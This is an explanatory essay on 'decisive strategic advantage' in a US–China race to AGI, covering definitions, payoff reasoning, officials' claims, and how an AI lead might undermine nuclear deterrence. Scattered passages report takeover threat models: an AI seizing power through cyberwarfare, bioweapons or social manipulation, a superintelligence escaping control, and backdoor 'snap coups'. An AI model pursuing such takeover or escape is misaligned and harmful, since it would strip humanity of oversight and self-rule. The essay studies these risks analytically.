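# Decisive strategic advantage: control over rivals as part of the prize in a race to AGI

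## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what would the winner of an AGI race get?

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead over all rivals, in technology and other areas, large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It is now common in the debate over the competition to build highly capable AI, especially between the United States and China. Many participants in that competition believe that whoever builds such AI first could overpower everyone else. If they are right, or if enough of them think so, companies and governments are competing not only for profit but also for the power to decide what others may do and for safety from others having that power over them.

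### AGI, superintelligence and a lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at practically all cognitive work. Researchers differ on the exact standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets it at the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at a well-educated adult and proposes measuring it with the test batteries psychologists use on people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires an AGI to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A developer could meet the lowest of these standards well before the highest, so rivals would learn little about whether the race is over from an announcement that somebody "has AGI".

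Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in practically all cognitive domains. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the scale with a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. They add that such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physical and computational limits would still apply. Anyone who claims that superintelligence would bring world domination therefore needs an argument beyond the definition.

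Superintelligence may not be necessary either. Kaj Sotala, an AI risk researcher, argued that an AI could be mediocre in most fields and still take over the world if it excelled in the few that matter for a takeover. His *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) names biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as candidates.

One developer's lead over the next can be measured in time or in capability. When progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. A six-month lead means a factor of about 1.4 in capability if capability doubles every year, and a factor of 64 if it doubles every month. Much of the argument about DSAs therefore depends on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

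### What the definition requires

Bostrom defined a DSA as a "level of technological and other advantages" that is enough for "complete world domination", so allies, geography and luck can count too. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) summarised Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, whose members debated the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. Joshua Fox took it as a model case because a few hundred men with superior technology defeated millions, and it happened twice. Others replied that the Spaniards owed much to disease and to the many local rebels who joined them. The conquests could still fit Bostrom's definition, since it includes advantages other than technology. Some years later, in the same thread, Daniel Kokotajlo added that an AI that took over the world might also do so by working through quarrelling human factions.

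A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is always relative to particular rivals. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 but would not today. Similarly, an AI system could give its developer a DSA while rivals have nothing like it, and stop doing so once they have built their own.

Domination also requires more than the ability to destroy. Sotala points out that whoever commands a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence. Yet no nuclear state can make another one obey. To dominate, the holder of a decisive strategic advantage may have to be safe from every attack that others could mount, now or later.

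In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that being "merely much more powerful" is not enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to install or protect the governments it wanted. His other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age technology and have met attempts at contact with violence. This example is weaker evidence because, as Mateusz partly concedes, industrial states have little to gain from the island and would find subduing it morally unacceptable. It shows more about what they are unwilling to do than about what they cannot do. Bostrom's definition sets no limit on the harm or sacrifice involved, so a democracy might be able to dominate the world, but only in ways its own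 voters would not accept.

Some writers use narrower terms. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman describe a "decisive military advantage" over states that lack superintelligence. A state could have this advantage and still struggle to govern the people it had defeated.

### Market leadership, hegemony and lesser advantages

A company that leads the AI market may lack a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). It earns more than its competitors, but governments keep their laws and armies, customers can leave, and competitors may catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count competition without a DSA as an AGI race, because they hold that a race needs a finishing line and economic output has none. That seems too strict, since firms race for market share all the time. But the losers do suffer different consequences when the winner gains a DSA.

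Hegemony means leading without ruling. A hegemon has the most weight in trade, alliances and security, and other states mostly go along because refusal is expensive, but refusal remains possible. Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for a world in which no authority stands above the states, and a hegemon operates inside that world. The holder of a DSA could abolish it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that such a state could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Mateusz describes two situations on the near side of that line. In one, the United States could win a war against all of BRICS, the group of states that includes China and Russia, but only with sizable losses. In the other, it bargains from a privileged position and still has to compromise. Both would be hegemony, and neither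 would be a DSA. (The same essay elsewhere uses "hegemony" for an American DSA, so the word needs watching.)

An actor can also be extremely dangerous without being able to dominate its rivals. Sotala coined "major strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning a risk of serious damage on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. The term is useful because an actor may have reasons to strike before it is strong enough to be sure of winning. Sotala imagines two AI systems, each of which could reach a DSA if it prepared for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each may act early even with a poor chance of success. Such an attempt could kill hundreds of millions of people without putting anyone in control.

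Bostrom's *singleton* is a political order that a DSA might help create. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. A DSA would let one party impose a singleton, but states could also create one by agreement, without any of them having a DSA. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. Its duration affects the stakes of the race, because control for ten years is worth less to a winner, and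 harms a loser less, than permanent control.

### Who could hold a DSA, and would they use it?

The definition does not limit the holder to states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include companies, and Bostrom allowed for an elite group or a single person. The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a small group could gain such an advantage by its own efforts. In a guest section of Grace's post, he observed that new technologies usually spread. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he called conceivable but unlikely.

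A small group could also gain a DSA by seizing an AI system that a large organisation has built. Bostrom distinguished the number of people who work on an AI project from the number who control it, and only control matters here. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger of "snap coups", in which an engineer or a hacker puts a backdoor into the system and whoever holds the key can override the state's political and military authorities. The citizens of the country that won the race would then lose too. Grace notes that the copies of one AI system might together outperform all of humanity, but nobody would have a DSA if separate customers controlled them for separate purposes.

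The AI itself could hold the decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might become the ruler in the new hierarchy. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect the first developer to dominate and people who expect human extinction largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop. They disagree about whether the developers would keep control of the AI.

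An actor may also hold a DSA and not use it. The standard example is the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. Fox argued in Grace's reading group that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it replenished its small stock of bombs. Another member, writing as Lumifer, was unconvinced because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities, Lumifer argued, might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. The United States may therefore have held back from using a DSA, or it may never have had one. American leaders could not have been certain which was true, and that uncertainty was a reason to hold back. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports a similar point from Bostrom, that people are wary of staking everything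 they have on an even chance of doubling it. He expected an artificial system to be less wary.

### Money, ruling and being ruled

The prize in an AGI race has parts that behave differently, and it helps to give them letters.

The money prize, *M*, is the part of the prize that the parties can divide and pay out, such as profit or extra output. It exists whether or not AGI brings a DSA. The value of ruling, *K*, is what control over the others is worth to the winner. A government might want control in order to spread its own political system, take resources, or enjoy ranking first. The loss from being ruled, *L*, is what a loser gives up by falling under the winner's control. Advocates of racing emphasize this loss. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that these advocates most often fear that an authoritarian state would win, dominate the world permanently, end free elections and entrench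 totalitarian control of the population.

*K* and *L* are easy to confuse because one side's victory produces both, but they are separate motives. A government may fear being ruled by foreigners without wanting to rule them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that competition between states arises "not from a desire for dominance" but from the need to protect national interests when no central authority will. Katzke and Futerman reconstruct the American case for racing in a similar way, as resting on the view that the United States could not tolerate a decisive disadvantage. An actor that seeks dominance only so that nobody can dominate it is moved by *L*, even if it looks aggressive from outside.

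Suppose two countries, A and B, are racing to build AGI. The winner earns a money prize of 10, in arbitrary units, and the loser earns nothing. If AGI brings no DSA, A is better off by 10 if it wins than if it loses. Now suppose that AGI does bring a DSA. A has no wish to rule B, so its *K* is 0, but it would count subjection to B as a loss of 100 in the same units. Winning still brings A 10, but losing now means a loss of 100, so the gap between the two outcomes grows from 10 to 110. Even if A thinks there is only a one in ten chance that B would use its advantage, the expected loss is 10 and the gap is 20, twice what the money alone would produce. B can reason the same way about A, so two countries that both have a *K* of 0 may race hard because neither can be sure of the other's intentions.

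Economists call this a contest, in which the parties put in effort they cannot recover and each one's effort raises its own chance of winning. Their incentive to compete comes from the prize spread, the difference between what a racer gets by winning and by losing. *M*, *K* and *L* all widen the spread. A deal to split the profits would narrow only the part due to *M*, because control is a positional good, which one party can have only at another's expense.

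Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racers' view with a table of payoffs. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. They note that only the order of the numbers matters. That order is the same whether a country wants control over its rival or only fears being controlled, so neither the table nor the racing itself reveals a country's motive. The motive matters when someone tries to stop the race. A country moved by fear of control (*L*) has good reason to stop once it is confident that its rival cannot or will not rule it, but that assurance does not give a country moved by desire for control (*K*) what it is racing for.

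Both *K* and *L*, in the sense of control over others, depend on the DSA. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in a footnote that without one, losing the race would be much less terrible than anticipated, since the other nations could jointly resist the winner and might catch up in time. But racers act on their beliefs about a DSA, and a mistaken belief that the winner would get one widens the spread as much as a true one. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. If China changed course for that reason, it would be acting on *L*.

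The same fear can lead a government to accept danger from the AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of the AI if the alternative were lagging behind a rival. If the AI took power, the country that finished first would suffer *L* along with everyone else, and no human would gain *K*.

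## Who believes that an AGI lead would bring dominance?

Some people who speak of "winning" the AI race mean that the leader could overpower its rivals, or that the rivals could no longer defend themselves. Others mean only that it is good to be ahead and dangerous to be behind, which is a claim of leadership rather than dominance. Only a claim of dominance amounts to belief in a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Founders and heads of American AI laboratories have made such claims since at least 2017. American officials mostly make claims of leadership, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went much further in September 2026.

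### Laboratory leaders

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In the email, which opens the collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he did not claim that whoever developed AI first could dominate the others.

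In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, warned that AGI could let a person, rather than a state, gain dominance. The founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and Elon Musk wanted most of the shares and the post of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him, in emails that OpenAI (2024) later published, that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk already worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. Sutskever and Brockman shared that worry and thought it foolish to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead.

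In the same email, two of the founders, Sutskever and Brockman, treated money and control as separate prizes. They admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return guide them, and had not pressed the question of control because they thought their equity was good enough. They were now willing to give up the equity, but not to let one man control AGI. Musk had told them that he did not want such control, and a week earlier he had proposed a board on which his initial control would shrink to about 25% influence. They did not trust him to let it shrink, and he replied to their email within minutes that he had had enough.

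These emails were not written to persuade legislators or investors, so they are better evidence of sincere belief than most public statements. The record is partial, though, because OpenAI chose what to publish while Musk was suing it. The emails also show that a person can fear an AGI dictatorship without being willing to take every risk to win the race. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and proposed that OpenAI adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, the reverse of the Cold War slogan that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall. In its December 2024 commentary on the emails, OpenAI wrote only of leadership, calling it "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI".

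Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake in the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who quote the passage, say the essay has reportedly been influential in American policy circles.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is harder to classify. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and then offer other countries a share in the benefits of AI if they supported its strategy. Mateusz treats this as equivalent to a DSA. The wording fits hegemony at least as well, since a coalition that could completely dominate everyone would not need to offer benefits in exchange for support. Amodei said more about the purpose of the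 advantage in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he rejected AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda against a democracy's own citizens, but wanted democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". That goes beyond defence but does not amount to ruling other countries.

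In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that if Chinese projects took the lead and kept control of their AI, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). He was arguing for slower development at the time, so belief in dominance does not always lead to a call for maximum speed. It did lead him to limit the slowdown to what the American lead allowed.

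Some also still fear that a private company or individual could use AI to gain dominance. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Altman named excessive power in the hands of one person or company as one of two major risks from AI. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that laboratories with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. Segal adds that superintelligence is "not a given".

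### American officials

In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The comparison with the atomic bomb suggests a decisive weapon, but the recommendation does not specify what the winner could do to the loser. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". That sentence does not define victory, so it counts as a claim about leadership rather than dominance.

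Statements from 2026 vary more. In June Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that AI "has the ability to create superpowers" (Quaggin 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). This is a large claim but not one of dominance, since the Cold War had two superpowers and neither could rule the other. The same week Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI, which is a claim about leadership.

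On 8 September Bessent went further. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he told an audience in Washington, and if China pulled away "then nothing else would matter". He indicated that the large American defence budget would not protect the country. If armed force no longer protects a state from its rival, the rival has something close to a DSA, so this is the clearest official claim of dominance. In the reported remarks he did not explain how this would happen. The remarks also had a domestic purpose, since Bessent seemed to be answering Americans who were upset about data centres near their homes, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Four days later Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead, but his agreement adds no evidence for the claim.

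President Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins", which Kumari cites from Reuters, could mean almost anything. On 4 October 2026 he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its task, according to the post reproduced in India TV's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the post is not evidence that Trump expects machines far beyond human ability, let alone that he expects them to bring domination.

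Clayton has also said that "the risk of not being first is high", because it increases the risks from adversaries, while being first would help the United States to address them (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). On 13 October, after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in the company's offices, he called winning the race "a national security prerogative". Three days later he named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and said, "We need to stay ahead of them" (Frudd, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*, 2026). These remarks describe a lead that a country has to keep defending, whereas a decisive strategic advantage would end the race.

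By 10 November Bessent's tone was milder. Before a new round of US-China talks on AI risks, he spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He may have changed his mind since September, or he may have softened his tone for a different audience, the National Committee on US-China Relations.

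### Is China racing to AGI?

Almost all of these statements assume that China is a determined competitor. It certainly is one in AI, where its State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country a world leader by 2030. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing to AGI only if the wish to get there first is the main motive behind its AI policy. A government that wants better factories, better surveillance and a larger share of the world market can spend heavily on AI without racing to AGI in this sense.

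In 2025 the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for signs that China met it and found none in its public rhetoric, in the published evidence on investment, or in any concentration of the resources such a project would need. Mateusz reached a similar view early that year, concluding that the Chinese Communist Party had not stated a clear position on AI that could bring a decisive strategic advantage, treated AI as one major priority among many, and seemed interested mostly in particular applications. Mateusz also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who found that the American commission had given no evidence for its claim that the Chinese government intended to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

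Computing power is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to Segal, in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power used to train and run AI, and China had about 15%. American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, so its low share could as easily mean that it can't get more computing power as that it doesn't want more.

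Chinese companies' use of their models also looks more commercial than strategic. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a spring 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, rejects the idea of a single state-directed effort by describing firms with quite different businesses. Zhipu AI earns over 60% of its revenue from deploying AI for other companies, MiniMax earns roughly 70% from selling access to its models abroad, and Alibaba gave its Qwen models away to attract cloud customers. These cases are good evidence against a single state-directed effort, but they don't show what the companies hope to build, because American laboratories that openly pursue AGI also depend on subscriptions and sales of access.

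Beijing's interest in AGI seems to have grown somewhat since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is "moving up the priority list" of Beijing's AI policy. It is still not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. In September American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. If the accusation is true, it shows a strong wish to keep up but not an attempt to be first, since a company that learns from a rival's model needs the rival to be ahead.

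All this evidence is public, so it cannot rule out a secret programme. But one large enough to overtake the American laboratories would need so many chips, engineers and power stations that it would be difficult to hide for long. The evidence best supports the view that China wants to be a leader in AI and takes AGI more seriously than it used to, but has not organised its policy around developing it first.

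Some critics think that Americans misjudge China's capability as well as its intent. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread what Beijing can do. Vagle compares them to the many Americans in the late 1950s who believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles when it was in fact behind.

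### Do the claims explain how dominance would follow?

Even if China were racing, somebody would still have to show that a lead produces domination. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, finds Amodei's claim about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries could lead in model performance, cyber defence, robotics and the use of AI in factories. Drones also need minerals, components, factories and trained units, which a better model does not supply. Bauschard thinks the important question is what one side could do that the other could not detect, counter or recover from.

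His second objection is less convincing. He accuses Amodei of warning that AI may escape human control and then treating China's AI as an obedient tool. But in the passage he quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that they could dominate democracies "even if they avoid those risks". The claim about dominance therefore covers only the case in which China keeps control of its AI.

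CNAS objects more generally that a state that built AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would first have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. AGI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes the conversion might not work at all. Yet CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets AGI first, which suggests that it still considers coming second very dangerous.

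Advocates of racing often leave their argument implicit, as in the claim that "whoever wins AI wins." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, spell out the steps. AGI would automate most or all labour, large groups of AGI systems would then speed up economic and technological progress, and the resulting superiority would become military superiority. Each of these steps could fail.

Many of the people who make these claims also gain from them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used competition with China to argue for lighter regulation and military contracts. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win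 the AI War". Wang was head of Scale AI at the time, and the company was seeking a larger role for AI in the military. The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it does not independently confirm Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding about China.

Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes further and calls the Chinese threat a performance by executives and officials to justify an unpopular build-out of AI. The 2017 emails count against such a sweeping view, because Sutskever and Brockman expressed their fear of an AGI dictatorship privately to Musk, whose money they needed, and lost his funding as a result. Self-interest is a good reason to ask for the missing steps of the argument, but it does not show that the speakers are insincere or wrong.

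### How belief can start a race

Because racers act on what they believe about a DSA, a public claim that the winner will dominate can make a rival race harder. In the earlier example, countries A and B compete for a money prize of 10, each would lose 100 if ruled by the other, and neither wishes to rule the other. Suppose B thinks that if A wins, there is a 5% chance that A will end up ruling it. B's prize spread is then 10 plus 5, or 15. If A's leaders then declare that whoever wins will dominate the world, and B raises its estimate to 30%, the spread becomes 40, although no AI system has improved and A's intentions haven't changed. B works harder, and A takes this as proof that B was racing all along.

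Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the case for racing could be self-fulfilling, because a country that races may convince its opponent that it must race too. Mateusz makes the same point about the commission's Manhattan Project proposal, saying it might start the competition it was meant to respond to.

There is some evidence that one country's announcements can influence AI developers in another. On 21 July 2017 Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's new AI plan to his OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed the same day and outlined a path from a non-profit to a for-profit company and eventually to a "government project". The founders had begun to discuss a for-profit structure before the article appeared, mainly because they needed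 money for computing power, so the Chinese plan was at most an additional reason.

More recently, Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, accused Washington of seeking AI dominance and said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He said this is why China is "so committed to push forward AI leadership". NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him alongside Bessent's warning that "China won't pause". Gao does not speak for the government, and China had its AI plan years before Americans began talking publicly about decisive advantages. But he gives the same reason as Bessent and Amodei, which is fear of being ruled.

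The damage from American talk of dominance depends on whether China responds to what the United States does. If Bessent is right that China will press on regardless, such talk has little effect on Chinese policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a rival is substantially less likely to race if the other side holds back. AGI's rise on Beijing's list of priorities fits their view, but it would also have happened if Chinese officials had ignored the rhetoric and watched the technology improve.

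## How could a lead in AGI become military dominance?

In the usual argument, one developer automates AI research and pulls further ahead. It then uses its AI systems to develop weapons and deploys them before anyone can counter them, which lets it disarm or coerce every other state. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a similar sequence leading to a decisive military advantage and new "wonder weapons". Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, goes further. He thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, even against a rival with nuclear weapons.

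The early steps take place mostly inside computers and have the most evidence. The later steps involve factories, oceans and other countries' nuclear forces, and are much more doubtful.

### Automated research and the intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion requires that AI can do most of the work of AI research and that improvements do not become too hard to find. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months. If each improvement needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs three times as much work, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing the research.

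In the accelerating case, a rival on the same path but six months behind is one improvement behind after the first year. After 46 months it is five improvements behind, and its research is 32 times slower than the leader's. A small lead could therefore become a large one even if the leader does nothing to hold its rival back. In the example, research speed would become infinite after 48 months, so some limit on chips, energy or ideas must stop the acceleration before then. IAPS expects that limit to be far away, with many orders of magnitude still to gain from chip production and better algorithms.

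Recent evidence is mostly about whether AI can do the work. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, cites measurements by the research organisation METR that show exponential growth in the length of tasks AI models can complete. Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

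There is less evidence on how fast improvements become harder to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Brundage and Werner on diminishing returns to computing power and data, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. They add that better algorithms might avoid this limit, but leave the question open. They also object that very fast, incautious development makes developers more likely to lose control of the AI, which would leave no state with the advantage.

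### From a design to a working weapon

This step is difficult to argue about because nobody can list the weapons a superintelligence would invent. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of the same collection, complains that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect against it and discussion becomes pointless. Pimpale narrows the possibilities by suggesting that early superintelligence would probably reach the easier technologies first, which are the ones people already foresee for the next 20 to 50 years. People have foreseen weapons decades ahead before, as when H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one.

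Fielding a weapon takes much longer than foreseeing it. Suppose a programme takes ten years, six for research and four for testing and building. If AI makes the research ten times faster, it takes 0.6 years and the whole programme takes 4.6, about nine times as long as a six-month lead. Even if the research took no time, testing and building would still take four years. If they also became ten times faster, the programme would take one year. To finish within six months, the whole programme would have to go 20 times faster.

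The rival will also be working during those 4.6 years. If it gets equally good AI six months after the leader and copies the programme, it will have the weapon six months after the leader does. It will also have had about four years to use that AI to work on a defence before the leader's weapon is ready. A short lead in AI therefore produces a short monopoly on the weapon, unless an intelligence explosion widens the lead in the meantime or the leader finds something much faster to build.

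Real programmes can take longer than the example. Construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). The paper is mainly concerned with how such delays affect defenders. If AI speeds up the discovery of ways to defeat a submarine fleet, a country that needs more than a decade to replace its submarines may be unable to keep up, so slow construction protects a rival only while its existing forces are good enough.

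AI could ease the bottleneck by making production cheaper. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, even without progress in robotics. Missiles and satellites need extensive engineering, testing and paperwork, and AI could do much of it. AI abilities have grown at roughly the same rate across fields, so Pimpale expects those in engineering to follow those in software. Anthropic has already begun training models on electrical engineering, and it demonstrated 3D modelling when it launched Claude Fable 5.

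The article's figures support a smaller saving. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two companies that launch satellites, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending, and sales and administration for another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% is the direct cost of what they sell, including technicians, materials and components. If AI eliminated the first two categories, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, direct costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale expects some savings there, because engineering and testing account for most of the price of many components. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

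Delay has causes besides money. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design requires thousands of small decisions by people who disagree, and that the armed forces then have to learn to use the weapon. The side that gains most from AGI may be the one that reorganises its defence industry best, which depends more on its government than on its AI.

Some military uses of AI would avoid most of these delays. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, co-author of a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and nuclear deterrence, told 80,000 Hours that AI could analyse intelligence the United States already collects, and that rivals might not notice the breakthrough. But they would see a network of sensors spreading across the oceans or a huge missile defence system being built, and would have time to respond. A sudden advantage is therefore more likely to come from software than from new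 hardware.

### Why nuclear retaliation is the hardest obstacle

A second-strike force is a nuclear force that can survive a first attack and retaliate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, give such forces much of the credit for preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each could expect to be destroyed in retaliation even if it launched a successful surprise attack. *The Manhattan Trap* accordingly treats the ability to undermine nuclear retaliation as a condition for a decisive military advantage.

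Lalwani describes three ways an attacker could avoid nuclear retaliation. It could destroy the rival's whole arsenal (a "splendid first strike"), disable the systems that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences that can stop the response. It could also combine these, so that missile defence only has to stop the surviving weapons. Pimpale argues that none of this is physically impossible and that deterrence has held because meeting all the requirements at once costs too much. If so, an AI lead that makes hardware much cheaper for one side would threaten deterrence.

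#### Submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are usually the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale imagines large constellations of satellites that use radar to look for the wakes of moving submarines, or lasers to look for the submarines themselves. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

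Each of these methods has limits. Pimpale acknowledges that radar detects wakes only in certain conditions, and that the lasers need clear weather and reach a depth of about 200 metres. Winter-Levy adds that most underwater drones cannot operate for long, that the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, and that an attacker would have to place some of its sensors in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also jam signals or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon notes that if submarines became too easy to find in the open ocean, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

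The Cold War offers some evidence for both sides. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Yet according to Winter-Levy, the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once. That would have required sinking every submarine within minutes, which is much harder than tracking many of them.

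Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, look more vulnerable to AI. Satellites and aircraft produce more images than human analysts can examine, and machine learning is well suited to finding a known type of vehicle in them. AI would only have to narrow the search to an area small enough for an attacker to bombard. But the countermeasures are cheap. The defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks, drive the real ones faster, or destroy satellites in a crisis. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's, so a lead in AI does not translate directly into an advantage in finding the launchers.

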